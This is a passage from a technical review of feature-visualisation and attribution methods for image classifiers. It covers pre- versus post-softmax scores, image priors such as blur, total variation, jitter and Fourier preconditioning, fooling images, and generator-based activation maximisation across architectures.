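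*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem using Grad-CAM. After a change that made every class score depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer, the maps based on class scores were badly distorted, while those based on probabilities stayed the same. The change was deliberate tampering, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a large effect. Still, a classifier's predictions do not fully determine its class scores.

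Srinivas and Fleuret suggest treating $\exp S_c(x)$ as proportional to the probability of image $x$ among images of class $c$. The softmax formula then follows from Bayes' rule, assuming that all classes are equally common, and maximising a class score means finding the most probable image under this implicit model of the class. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty also multiplies this probability by a bell curve centred on the average photograph. On this reading, a class image shows what is typical of "dog" under the network's implicit model, which may differ from the features the network uses to distinguish dogs from cats. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore doubt that such images help much in explaining classifications.

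Researchers still disagree about which output to use for saliency maps. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities, because they are the outputs that training is meant to get right. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sees limitations in both pre-softmax scores and probabilities and proposes a third quantity. For synthesised images, maximising the difference between two class scores would also avoid the problem, since $g$ cancels, but the image would show what separates the two classes rather than what either looks like.

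### What one maximum leaves out

A unit's strongest response may be far above the range that photographs produce. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimised for a model that predicts brain activity. The image activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. A synthesised image can therefore exaggerate the features a unit responds to, and its activation is a poor guide to the unit's usual response.

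A maximum also does not show how much the input can change before the response falls. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two types of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle only when the light and dark bands are in an exact position, while a complex cell responds wherever the bands fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, one position gives a slightly stronger response than the others, but they all give more than 80% of the maximum. Activation maximisation produces a single striped patch for each type of cell.

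Random restarts don't solve this. When Cadena and colleagues ran six searches on the model complex cell, four ended at the same best patch. So the agreement between Erhan and colleagues' nine starts is evidence of a single main peak, but that peak could be very broad.

Cadena and colleagues instead optimise several images together to look natural and differ as much as possible, while keeping the unit's average activation above 90% of its maximum. For the units in one early layer of VGG-19, this increased the smallest distance between any two images by a factor of 2 to 100. Units in a VGG-19 with random weights allowed much less variation, so the trained network had learned these invariances.

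Unlike VGG-19, ResNet-50 had almost no units in its early layers that responded to a pattern regardless of its exact position, as complex cells do. Cadena and colleagues note that ordinary activation maximisation would not have revealed this difference. ResNet-50's skip connections may be responsible, but the networks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The choice of target can also hide information about position. *Feature Visualization* mostly maximises a whole feature map rather than one unit. Every unit in the map applies the same filter, so the resulting image repeats the preferred pattern throughout. Cadena and colleagues found a unit that preferred a circular shape in the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the bottom left. Maximising all positions together produced only a field of slanted edges.

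*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* finds the maximum, then uses second derivatives there to work out which changes to the image reduce the response least. For one trained unit, these invariances were small shifts, rotations and changes of size. Units with random weights sometimes preferred neat gratings too, so a neat preferred image doesn't prove that a unit has learned anything. The invariances of these random units were messy, however. The accompanying code accepts any activation function, but the method suits smooth activations better because ReLU networks with max-pooling are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

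Some units have several separate peaks. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, suppose the second has a weight of 0.8 instead of 1. The response is then 1 at (1, 0) and 0.8 at (−1, 0). A search that starts with a negative $x_1$ ends at the second peak, but Erhan and colleagues kept only the best result, so their method would discard this peak.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) looked for such peaks in CaffeNet. They sorted the roughly 1300 training photographs of a class into ten groups, averaged 15 similar photographs from each group, and started a search from each average. The results for "grocery store" included rows of produce and the front of a shop, and those for "bell pepper" included red, yellow and green peppers. Because these starting points already contain the colours and layout of real photographs, the results show that the unit responds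 to these variants, but not that a search from noise would find them.

Other units respond to things that have little in common. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit for which the nine photographs that activated it most all showed human faces, although it also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

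Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, start from a unit's preferred image and search for images that differ from it as much as possible while keeping the unit active. For class units in ResNet-50, the results depended on where they measured the difference. Maximising it in the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising it in a middle layer mainly changed texture, and in a deep layer, the object's pose. These "invariant" images do not always preserve the unit's activation. In a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, the images found by maximising the pixel difference lowered the activation by 34% on average.

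A clear picture doesn't show that a single unit is the right thing to study. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found no distinction between individual units in high layers and random weighted combinations of them. *Feature Visualization* reports that random combinations often look meaningful, but less often than single units do. Activation maximisation works on combinations too, since they also have gradients. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a layer's activations. It uses an L2 penalty, as Simonyan and colleagues did, and also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

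## Which constraints make the synthesised images recognisable?

Unconstrained gradient ascent on a large convolutional network usually finds images that excite a unit strongly but look like noise. Researchers therefore add an image prior, a constraint that keeps the search close to natural images. Most hand-designed priors target one flaw in these images, such as extreme pixel values or very fine patterns.

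### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, followed the gradient of a class probability in a copy of AlexNet, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus slight noise. They stopped when the class probability reached 99.99%, compared with the network's median confidence of 86.7% on real photographs it classified correctly. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. With an L2 penalty like Simonyan and colleagues', some features of the class became visible, and the average confidence was still 98.6%.

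Nguyen and colleagues also found such images without gradients, using an evolutionary search that changes images at random and keeps those that raise the probability of some class. When the search changed pixels independently, the median confidence reached 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 of the 1000 classes reached at least 99%. They then represented each image as a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position, which favours smooth, symmetrical and repeated patterns. With this representation, the median reached 88.11% after 5000 generations.

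People could not name the objects in most of these regular images either. Once told the class, they could often find one of its features, such as the orange of a starfish against blue water. Removing fine noise is therefore not enough to make an image recognisable.

The fooling images depended partly on architecture. Two copies of AlexNet trained from different random weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the rate was 20.7% for images evolved for GoogLeNet and 17.3% for images evolved for AlexNet. These rates are far above chance, so networks trained on the same photographs share some weaknesses, but most of the images did not transfer to the other architecture.

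Retraining helped only partly. When Nguyen and colleagues added 9000 fooling images to the training set as an extra class, the median confidence that evolved images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images made with the same technique into the extra class, because it had learned to detect the style of image rather than to reject unrecognisable ones.

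Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only to tell classes apart. Training does not teach it which images are likely to occur, so it can assign a high class probability to images unlike any photograph. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues use this idea to interpret image priors. If $p(x)$ is the probability of seeing image $x$ at all and $P_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, then

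$$\log p(x, c) = \log P_c(x) + \log p(x)$$

The classifier supplies the first term on the right, and the prior is a rough substitute for the second. Without a prior, the search treats all images as equally likely.

### Extreme values, fine patterns and faint backgrounds

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Jason Yosinski and colleagues apply the prior directly to the image after each step of gradient ascent:

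$$x \leftarrow r\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation, $\eta$ is the step size, and $r$ is an operation that makes the image slightly more natural. They tried four such operations:

- L2 decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens fine patterns.
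- Clipping by size sets the faintest pixels to zero. Almost every pixel has some gradient, so without clipping the search also fills the background with faint patterns.
- Clipping by contribution sets a pixel to zero if its value times its gradient, added up over the three colours, is close to zero.

Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the images:

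| L2 decay per step | Blur width | Faintest pixels removed | Pixels with least contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | None |
| 0.3 | None | 20% | None |
| 0.0001 | 1.0, every 4 steps | None | None |
| None | 0.5, every 4 steps | None | 90% |

They judged the third combination best. It uses very little decay and no clipping, so the blur probably accounts for most of the improvement in those images. They also recommend looking at all four styles together, because some show fine texture and others only the important regions.

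Stride and pooling cause some of the fine patterns, as described earlier for gradient maps. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of AlexNet-like networks, the five filters that detect the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90 on real photographs, compared with 5.4 for the five that detect the finest edges. For a unit in the next layer to use both kinds equally, its weights for the fine filters must be about 17 times as large as those for the coarse filters. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so gradient ascent would change fine patterns too much. If they are right, even a network without stride or pooling would need a prior against fine patterns.

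### Total variation

Blurring weakens real edges as well as noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, instead penalise total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a total variation penalty to reconstruct photographs from a layer's output, and others adopted it for activation maximisation. When its exponent $\beta$ is 1, the penalty along a row is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Going from 0 to 4 therefore adds 4, whether the change happens in one jump or in four steps of 1. This penalises sharp edges no more than gradual ones, but it heavily penalises a row that alternates between 0 and 4.

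However, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ produced isolated spikes when the network contained strides or max-pooling. These operations sample only some positions, so the search can satisfy the network by changing a few pixels. Suppose one pixel has to reach 4 on a background of 0. The search can raise that pixel alone (a spike), or also raise its four nearest neighbours to 2 and the diagonal ones to 1 (a bump):

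| | Penalty for the spike | Penalty for the bump |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 13.7 | 25.4 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 64 | 48 |

With $\beta = 1$, the total-variation penalty is lower for a spike than for a bump, and with $\beta = 2$ the order reverses. Mahendran and Vedaldi removed the spikes by choosing $\beta = 2$, but the images then looked washed out, because a jump of 4 has a penalty of 16, while four steps of 1 have a total penalty of 4. The best value of $\beta$ depends partly on how the network shrinks its feature maps.

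### Random shifts

Another prior, known as jitter, requires the image to excite the unit even after small changes in position. In their 2016 work on multifaceted visualisation, Nguyen and colleagues credit it to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). In the version they describe, the image is 272 pixels wide but the network takes only 227, so each step updates a randomly placed window.

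Jitter counters the checkerboard patterns that stride causes. In the earlier example of a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2, successive pixels received gradients of 1, 2, 1, 2. If we shift the image by one pixel, the same pixels receive 2, 1, 2, 1, and the average over both positions is 1.5 everywhere. Jitter also changes which pixels fall into each max-pooling region, so it should average out some of the irregular noise that pooling causes.

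Deep layers cause patterns that repeat over longer distances, which a small blur weakens much less than short ones. A blur with a width of 1 pixel reduces a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels to about 1% of its strength, but leaves 73% of one that repeats every 8 pixels. Jitter can average out both if the shifts are large enough. In this example the window can move by 45 pixels, which is more than the 32 pixels that CaffeNet's strides multiply to by the last pooling layer.

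On CaffeNet, Nguyen and colleagues found that jitter gave crisp images but did not correct unnatural colours or stop fragments of objects from repeating. Adding jitter to their version of total variation did not visibly improve the images. Combining jitter with a blur that weakened during the search worked as well as total variation. Several combinations of priors can therefore give similar results on one network, at least by eye.

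### Searching over waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization*, the article on GoogLeNet, applies jitter and small random rotations and rescalings to the image. It also optimises the image's Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that make it up, instead of its pixel values.

The article scales the coefficients so that all frequencies have equal energy. Let $x_f$ be the strength of a wave in the image and $s_f$ its typical strength in photographs. The search adjusts $c_f = x_f / s_f$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $c_f$ is $s_f$ times the gradient for $x_f$, and any change in $c_f$ changes the image by $s_f$ times as much. One step of size $\epsilon$ therefore changes the wave by

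$$\Delta x_f = \epsilon\, s_f^2\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_f}$$

If a fine wave is typically a tenth as strong as a coarse one, the same gradient changes it by only a hundredth as much.

Colours need a similar correction because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and searches over uncorrelated combinations of the three colours.

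This technique, called preconditioning, differs from a penalty because it leaves the possible maxima where they are. It changes how quickly the search moves in each direction, and so which local maximum it reaches. Fine patterns grow slowly, but they can still build up if the gradient favours them at every step. A checkerboard from a strided layer stays in the same place throughout the search, so it could build up in this way. Random shifts prevent this by moving the image, which is a good reason to use the two together. (Magnitude-constrained optimisation, a later method, fixes the strength of each frequency.)

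### One image for each kind of photograph

Even smooth images with natural colours can mix several versions of an object. A search for "bell pepper" may produce part of a red pepper in one corner and part of a green one in another. Multifaceted visualisation, introduced in the previous section, is designed to avoid this by starting each search from the average of a group of similar photographs.

To find these groups, Nguyen and colleagues record the 4096 outputs of a fully connected layer for each photograph. They reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. They then divide the points into clusters with k-means and synthesise one image for each cluster. To visualise a hidden unit instead of a class, they group the 1000 validation images that activate it most.

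Images from different clusters barely differed in the first two layers. They began to differ in rotation, pose and colour from the third layer, and differed in the number and kind of objects in deeper layers. The method also produced more natural colours than earlier methods, especially in backgrounds.

The starting image only partly determines the result. A search that started from stuffed peppers produced a whole pepper, perhaps because the stuffing has little effect on the unit. For one hidden unit, searches that started from a photocopier and from a truck both produced a yellow dog. Some of the images for "grocery store" looked so much like rows of fruit that the network gave a higher probability to "custard apple" or "fig", whereas the fooling images did make the intended class the most probable one.

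The images still contained repeated fragments, so Nguyen and colleagues biased the search towards the centre. The search begins with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce a single blurry object, and then updates the central pixels more often than those at the edges. This reduced the repetition but did not always leave a single object.

### Settings for one network may not suit another

The usual recipes come from very few networks. Yosinski and colleagues tuned theirs on a variant of AlexNet, multifaceted visualisation used CaffeNet, and *Feature Visualization* used GoogLeNet. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that different architectures, particularly those of different depths, often need different settings for the best results. If two networks give different images under the same settings, the difference may come from the settings rather than from the features the networks have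 learned.

Decay and blur do not depend on the size of the gradient. When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the step size in their fooling experiments, kept the decay the same and blurred slightly more, these priors became much more dominant and many classes never reached 99% confidence. A network with smaller gradients would have the same problem even without a reduced step size.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes a similar problem in style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another by optimising it through a trained classifier. Almost everyone used VGG for this because other architectures consistently gave poor results. Researchers had suggested that VGG keeps more information because it is so large, or that other networks shrink their feature maps more aggressively. The article suggests that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most newer networks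 may also contribute.

VGG's convolutions all have a stride of 1, which fits this suspicion. Its max-pooling layers still make the gradients noisy, but this noise changes with the image, so it may build up less during a search than a fixed checkerboard pattern would.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* replaced pixels with scaled Fourier coefficients, and style transfer then gave attractive results on a network where it had previously failed. This suggests that the choice of variables can make a method less dependent on architecture. But the article's example covers only one network, and its implementation also used random transformations. Style transfer matches the activity of many units at once, so its success does not guarantee that GoogLeNet's settings will work for a single unit in a ResNet.

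### Does the image come from the network or the prior?

A stronger prior makes an image clearer, but it also makes it harder to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the prior. *Feature Visualization* places the options on a scale, from no prior to choosing photographs from the dataset. Weak priors leave patterns that would never occur in a photograph, while strong ones can add things that don't excite the unit themselves but tend to appear alongside what does.

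Yosinski and colleagues argue convincingly that the structure in their images comes from the classifier rather than from their hand-designed priors. Their blur and clipping contain no information about objects, yet some of their synthesised beetles had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, and a blur can't arrange legs around a body. Their choice of settings is harder to defend, because they kept the combinations whose images looked best to them. If a unit responds to a pattern that people can't recognise, this procedure will tend to hide it.

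The answer is less convincing for multifaceted visualisation, which starts from real photographs and favours a single central object. Nguyen and colleagues take the resulting images as further evidence that classifiers learn the global structure of objects. Two years earlier, the same three researchers had concluded from the fooling images that networks tend to learn local features instead. They found that many of these images repeated a pattern, and that removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly.

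The two sets of images may be compatible. The fooling images show that a network can be almost certain of a class without a whole, correctly arranged object, but its weights still contain some information about how the parts fit together, as the beetles show. Yosinski and colleagues argued that earlier priors had been too weak to reveal this information, and that a learned prior might reveal more.

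A learned prior, such as a generator network, contains information about real objects, which makes it harder to tell whether a feature comes from the prior, the network being studied or both. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their survey, but reply that their generator could also produce unrealistic images, including blurry and cut-up ones, so it does not turn everything into a plausible photograph.

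## Does a learned image generator carry over from one architecture to another?

A generator network turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image, so activation maximisation can search over codes instead of pixels. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) introduced this method in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* and tried one generator on several classifiers. The images were best for CaffeNet, the network whose features the generator had learned to invert.

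### Training a generator to invert CaffeNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) introduced the generator in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They trained it to reconstruct a photograph from the 4096 numbers that CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, fc6, outputs for that photograph.

Training the generator only to match the pixels gives blurry images. The fc6 outputs don't record exactly where every detail was, so the generator does best by averaging over the possible positions. For example, suppose a row of stripes has the values 0, 1, 0, 1. If the generator draws the stripes one position too far along, as 1, 0, 1, 0, the distance from the original is 2. A plain grey row of 0.5s has no stripes, but its distance is only 1.

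Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore combined three losses. For a photograph $x$ with code $y$ and a generator $G$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{img}\lVert G(y) - x\rVert^2 + \lambda_{feat}\lVert C(G(y)) - C(x)\rVert^2 - \lambda_{adv}\log D(G(y))$$

The image loss compares pixels. The feature loss compares the outputs of a fixed comparator network $C$, here CaffeNet up to its last pooling layer. The adversarial loss uses a discriminator $D$, which is trained to distinguish photographs from generated images. This loss is low when $D$ assigns the generated image a high probability of being real.

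Removing one loss at a time showed what each contributes. Without the feature loss, the images were sharp but showed the wrong objects, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry guess satisfies the remaining losses. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy, since many unnatural images produce the same features as a photograph. Removing the image loss did less harm, but made training less stable and caused flaws at the borders.

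Dosovitskiy and Brox also measured the errors of reconstructions from fc6. An error of 100% is the average distance between two unrelated photographs:

| Method | Error in the pixels | Error in the fc6 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search with a hand-designed prior | 80% | 19% |
| Generator with the image loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Generator with all three losses | 55% | 48% |

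The comparator's architecture can also affect the images. In a separate experiment with small images, using AlexNet as the comparator tended to spoil fine details such as petals. Dosovitskiy and Brox suspected that the stride of 4 in AlexNet's first layer was the cause. A generator trained this way may therefore miss some of the same details as its comparator.

### Searching over codes

To visualise a unit $h$ in a network $\Phi$, Nguyen and colleagues keep both networks fixed and look for the code

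$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. The gradient passes from the unit to the pixels as usual, and then through the generator to the code:

$$\frac{\partial \Phi_h}{\partial y} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial y}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial \Phi_h}{\partial x}$$

Passing the pixel gradient back through the generator to its code can remove noise from the gradient. Suppose a strided layer gives four pixels the gradients 1, 2, 1, 2, which form a checkerboard pattern, and a toy generator has two code numbers, each of which sets the brightness of a different pair of neighbouring pixels. Each code number then gets a gradient of 1 + 2 = 3, so all four pixels change by the same amount, and the checkerboard disappears because this generator can't produce it.

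Nguyen and colleagues also restricted each of the 4096 code numbers to the range from 0 to $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is that number's standard deviation over validation photographs. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 ends in a ReLU. Clipping improved the images substantially. They chose the other settings by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking images, because the activation didn't correlate with how recognisable an image was.

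Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained to invert four layers of CaffeNet. Codes from convolutional layers 3 and 5 typically gave repeated fragments of objects, while codes from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 gave more coherent objects, with fc6 the best. Convolutional codes are much better for reconstructing a photograph, but a reconstruction starts from a code that already describes a consistent scene, whereas activation maximisation has to build one from scratch. Each number in a convolutional code affects only a small region, so the search has to coordinate many regions without anything that represents, say, how many robins the picture contains. An fc6 unit, by contrast, receives input from the whole image. They also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to optimise simply because they contain far more numbers.

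### One generator, five networks

Training a new generator for every classifier is expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the fc6 generator works on other networks. They judged all the results by eye:

| Network under study | Training data | Difference from CaffeNet | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | None | Best |
| AlexNet | 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of places | Almost none | Good |
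| Video network | 13,320 videos of 101 human activities | Mixes CaffeNet with Zeiler and Fergus's network | Recognisable, but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 22 layers, Inception modules | Worse than CaffeNet's |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 50 layers, skip connections | Worse than GoogLeNet's |

Changing the subject matter alone had little effect on image quality. The generator had learned from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, but it produced convincing scenes for the places network. The images got worse when the training photographs stayed the same and only the network changed, from CaffeNet to GoogLeNet or ResNet-50.

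Lower accuracy can't explain the worse images from ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, because both are more accurate than CaffeNet. ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five guesses for 93.3% of photographs, and GoogLeNet for 88.9%. Among versions of CaffeNet, the more accurate networks did produce better images. Copies trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet reached 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new photographs, and their images were recognisable but worse than those of the network trained on all of ImageNet, which reached 57.4%. Image quality may therefore help compare versions of one architecture, but it is a poor guide to which of two architectures is better.

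Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The generator may work less well the more a network's architecture differs from CaffeNet's, or the gradient may become less useful as it passes through more layers. Their tests can't separate the two, because the networks least like CaffeNet are also the deepest.

The video network's results are some evidence that difference from CaffeNet matters. The network combines two eight-layer designs, so it is probably not much deeper than CaffeNet, but its images were still less sharp. However, the researchers point out that its training data also differed more from ImageNet. Depth alone is also a doubtful explanation for ResNet-50's results, because its skip connections should make its gradients less erratic than those of a plain 50-layer network.

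A cleaner test would train a second generator on ResNet-50's features and try both generators on both networks. If distance is the cause, each generator should work best on its own network. If depth is the cause, ResNet-50 should give worse images with either generator. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because ResNet-50 has no hidden fully connected layer like fc6. Its nearest equivalent is the list of channel averages before the class scores, which may contain less information about position. Another test would keep the original generator and replace the gradient with a gradient-free search.

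### Does the picture show the unit or the generator?

Nguyen and colleagues concluded from their CaffeNet images that classifiers learn the global structure of objects. To check that this structure didn't come from the generator, they trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each had 2000 classes, the usual 1000 and an altered copy of each. For the first network's altered classes, they cut each photograph into quarters and put the quarters back together in random order. For the second, they swapped the colour channels, and for the third, they blurred the photographs.

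They then synthesised images for both sets of classes with the same fc6 generator. The normal classes often gave coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours, while the altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details. They also compared the synthesised images with the closest training photographs and found no sign of copying.

The altered classes show that the generator doesn't prevent unnatural images when a unit responds more strongly to them, but they don't show what happens when a unit responds equally to natural and unnatural images. In these networks, the "brambling" unit had to respond more to a whole bird than to a cut-up one, because the cut-up version was a separate class. An ordinary classifier has no such class, so its "brambling" unit might respond equally to both. The generator would then probably still produce a whole bird, because it was trained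 on photographs of whole birds, and the image would wrongly suggest that the unit's response depended on the arrangement. To test this, one could train a network on whole and cut-up birds with the same label and see whether the generated images still show whole birds.

The generator may also add grass to the image for "lawn mower" even if the unit doesn't respond to grass, because mowers and grass usually appear together in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in the image lets us be more confident that the unit responds to it, but removing the grass and measuring the unit's response would be a more direct test.

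Nguyen and colleagues also investigated why some classes gave only patches of texture or an object at the edge of the picture. For five such classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", they moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into separate classes. After training on the new labels, the images generated for the standard-view classes showed whole buses and standing cats. So the generator could produce these objects, and the original images had probably reflected the variety of the training photographs. Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed a standard view, compared with 49% for "brambling". This percentage doesn't account for every case, since "cup" (18%) gave poor images and "joystick" (19%) gave good ones.

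All these tests used CaffeNet's architecture, on which the generator works best. With GoogLeNet or ResNet-50, an unclear image could still be due to either the unit or the generator.

### A learned prior for the code

The fc6 generator tends to draw the same composition for a class every time. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it gave close-ups of a flower against green, much like the nine photographs that excited the unit most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to get more variety by learning which codes are typical. Each step of their search changes the code in three ways:

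$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(y_t) - y_t\big) + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log P_c(G(y_t))}{\partial y_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The term with $\epsilon_1$ moves the code towards more typical codes, the term with $\epsilon_2$ raises the probability of class $c$, and the last term adds random noise. $R$ is a denoising autoencoder trained on codes with added noise. For slight noise with variance $\sigma^2$,

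$$\frac{R(y) - y}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial y}$$

so the direction in which the denoiser moves a code is also the direction in which codes become more probable. If codes were single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise had variance 0.01, the best denoiser would turn 2 into about 1.98. The formula gives −0.0198/0.01 = −1.98, close to the true slope of −2.

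A separate seven-layer denoiser barely improved the images. A better method was to generate an image from the code, pass it through CaffeNet, and use the resulting fc6 outputs as $R(y)$. The search then produced cardoons in varied settings. For a face-detecting unit in the fifth convolutional layer, it found human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house. The added noise was practically zero, so the variety must have come mainly from the learned prior.

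The "plug and play" in the name refers to swapping the network that guides the generator. The method gave realistic images for AlexNet trained on places, but worse ones for a network that writes captions. Some captions led to unrecognisable images, and the researchers again suspected that depth had weakened the gradient. Both networks build on AlexNet, so these swaps provide little evidence about transfer to another convolutional architecture. The method also depends more on CaffeNet than its predecessor did, because CaffeNet now helps determine which codes are typical.

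Diffusion models, which later became the leading image generators, also learn to remove noise, at many strengths. Their denoisers estimate the same kind of slope, so they can replace the autoencoder in this method. Researchers can train a diffusion model on photographs without any classifier's features, which would remove one possible reason for poor transfer. But the class gradient still has to pass through every layer of the network under study and be useful on the noisy images at the start, which look nothing like the photographs most classifiers learn from.

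In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) instead match distributions of features, and report clearer images across several modern architectures.

### Searching without a gradient

Researchers cannot compute a gradient for a real neuron. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, therefore used a genetic algorithm. They showed generated images to macaques, kept the codes for the images that made a neuron fire most, recombined those codes and added random changes. The resulting images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural images did, and the more a new image resembled the evolved one, the more strongly the neuron responded to it. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study with the same technique, confirms that the generator was the one trained on CaffeNet's fc6 outputs.

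Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested this technique on artificial networks in *XDream*, an experiment close to the gradient-free test suggested above. They used the fc6 generator on 100 units in each of four layers of several networks, including ResNets with 152 and 269 layers and three Inception networks. Each search used 10,000 images. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the best generated image gave an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. In the deeper networks, the generated images also typically gave higher activations than the best photograph, except in the early layers of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

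The fc6 generator can therefore excite units in architectures very different from CaffeNet, so its poor images for ResNet-50 don't prove that it is unable to produce images those units respond to. But Xiao and Kreiman measured activation, not how recognisable the images were, and the two can differ. In their tests, generators for several layers of CaffeNet activated class units equally well, although Nguyen and colleagues had seen clear differences between the images.

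Another of their experiments is slight evidence against the gradient explanation. They estimated the slope by changing the code a little and measuring the response. For the class units of Inception-ResNet-v2, a very deep network, following this slope worked better than the genetic algorithm. So the slope was still useful in a deep network, although estimating it this way smooths over small irregularities that backpropagation would include. When they added noise to imitate real neurons, this method often failed, while the genetic algorithm was much more robust.

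### The same unit through two generators

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared the fc6 generator with BigGAN on the same unit. BigGAN makes pictures of objects from a code of only 256 numbers. Its images look more like photographs, but the fc6 generator is better at reconstructing arbitrary photographs, because BigGAN tends to produce an image of an object whatever the target is.

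They ran paired searches on neurons in three areas of the macaque visual system, from the early area V1 through V4 to the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), and counted how often each generator clearly raised the firing rate:

| Area | fc6 generator | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

At one site in PIT, the fc6 generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both images excited the site about equally. The bird's neck had a curved edge like the one in the fc6 image, so the site may have been responding to the curve. Someone who saw only BigGAN's image could easily have concluded that the site was selective for birds.

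Across all sites, images from the two generators were only slightly more similar when they came from the same site than when they came from different ones (0.414 against 0.397, measured with a ResNet-50's features). The difference is statistically reliable, but so small that the images' appearance must depend mostly on the generator. Wang and Ponce found the same pattern for units in convolutional networks.

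For those artificial units, the fc6 generator gave higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, whether or not the search used gradients. Wang and Ponce attribute this to the tendency of convolutional networks to rely on texture. It could also be because the fc6 generator learned from the features of a convolutional network, or because its code is 16 times as long as BigGAN's. They acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effects of the generators' different architectures, training and features. BigGAN's images are more realistic, so a realistic generator, including a diffusion model, isn't necessarily the best one for finding what a unit responds to.

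## Do the methods work on residual networks and vision transformers?

The hand-designed priors that worked on AlexNet and VGG often give noisy images on deeper networks. A generator network adds its own information about objects to the images, and Nguyen and colleagues' generator still gave poor images for ResNet-50. Later researchers therefore returned to priors that contain no information about objects. They also had to adapt saliency methods to attention and layer normalisation, which vision transformers (ViTs) use but older convolutional networks don't.

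### Fixing the strength of every frequency

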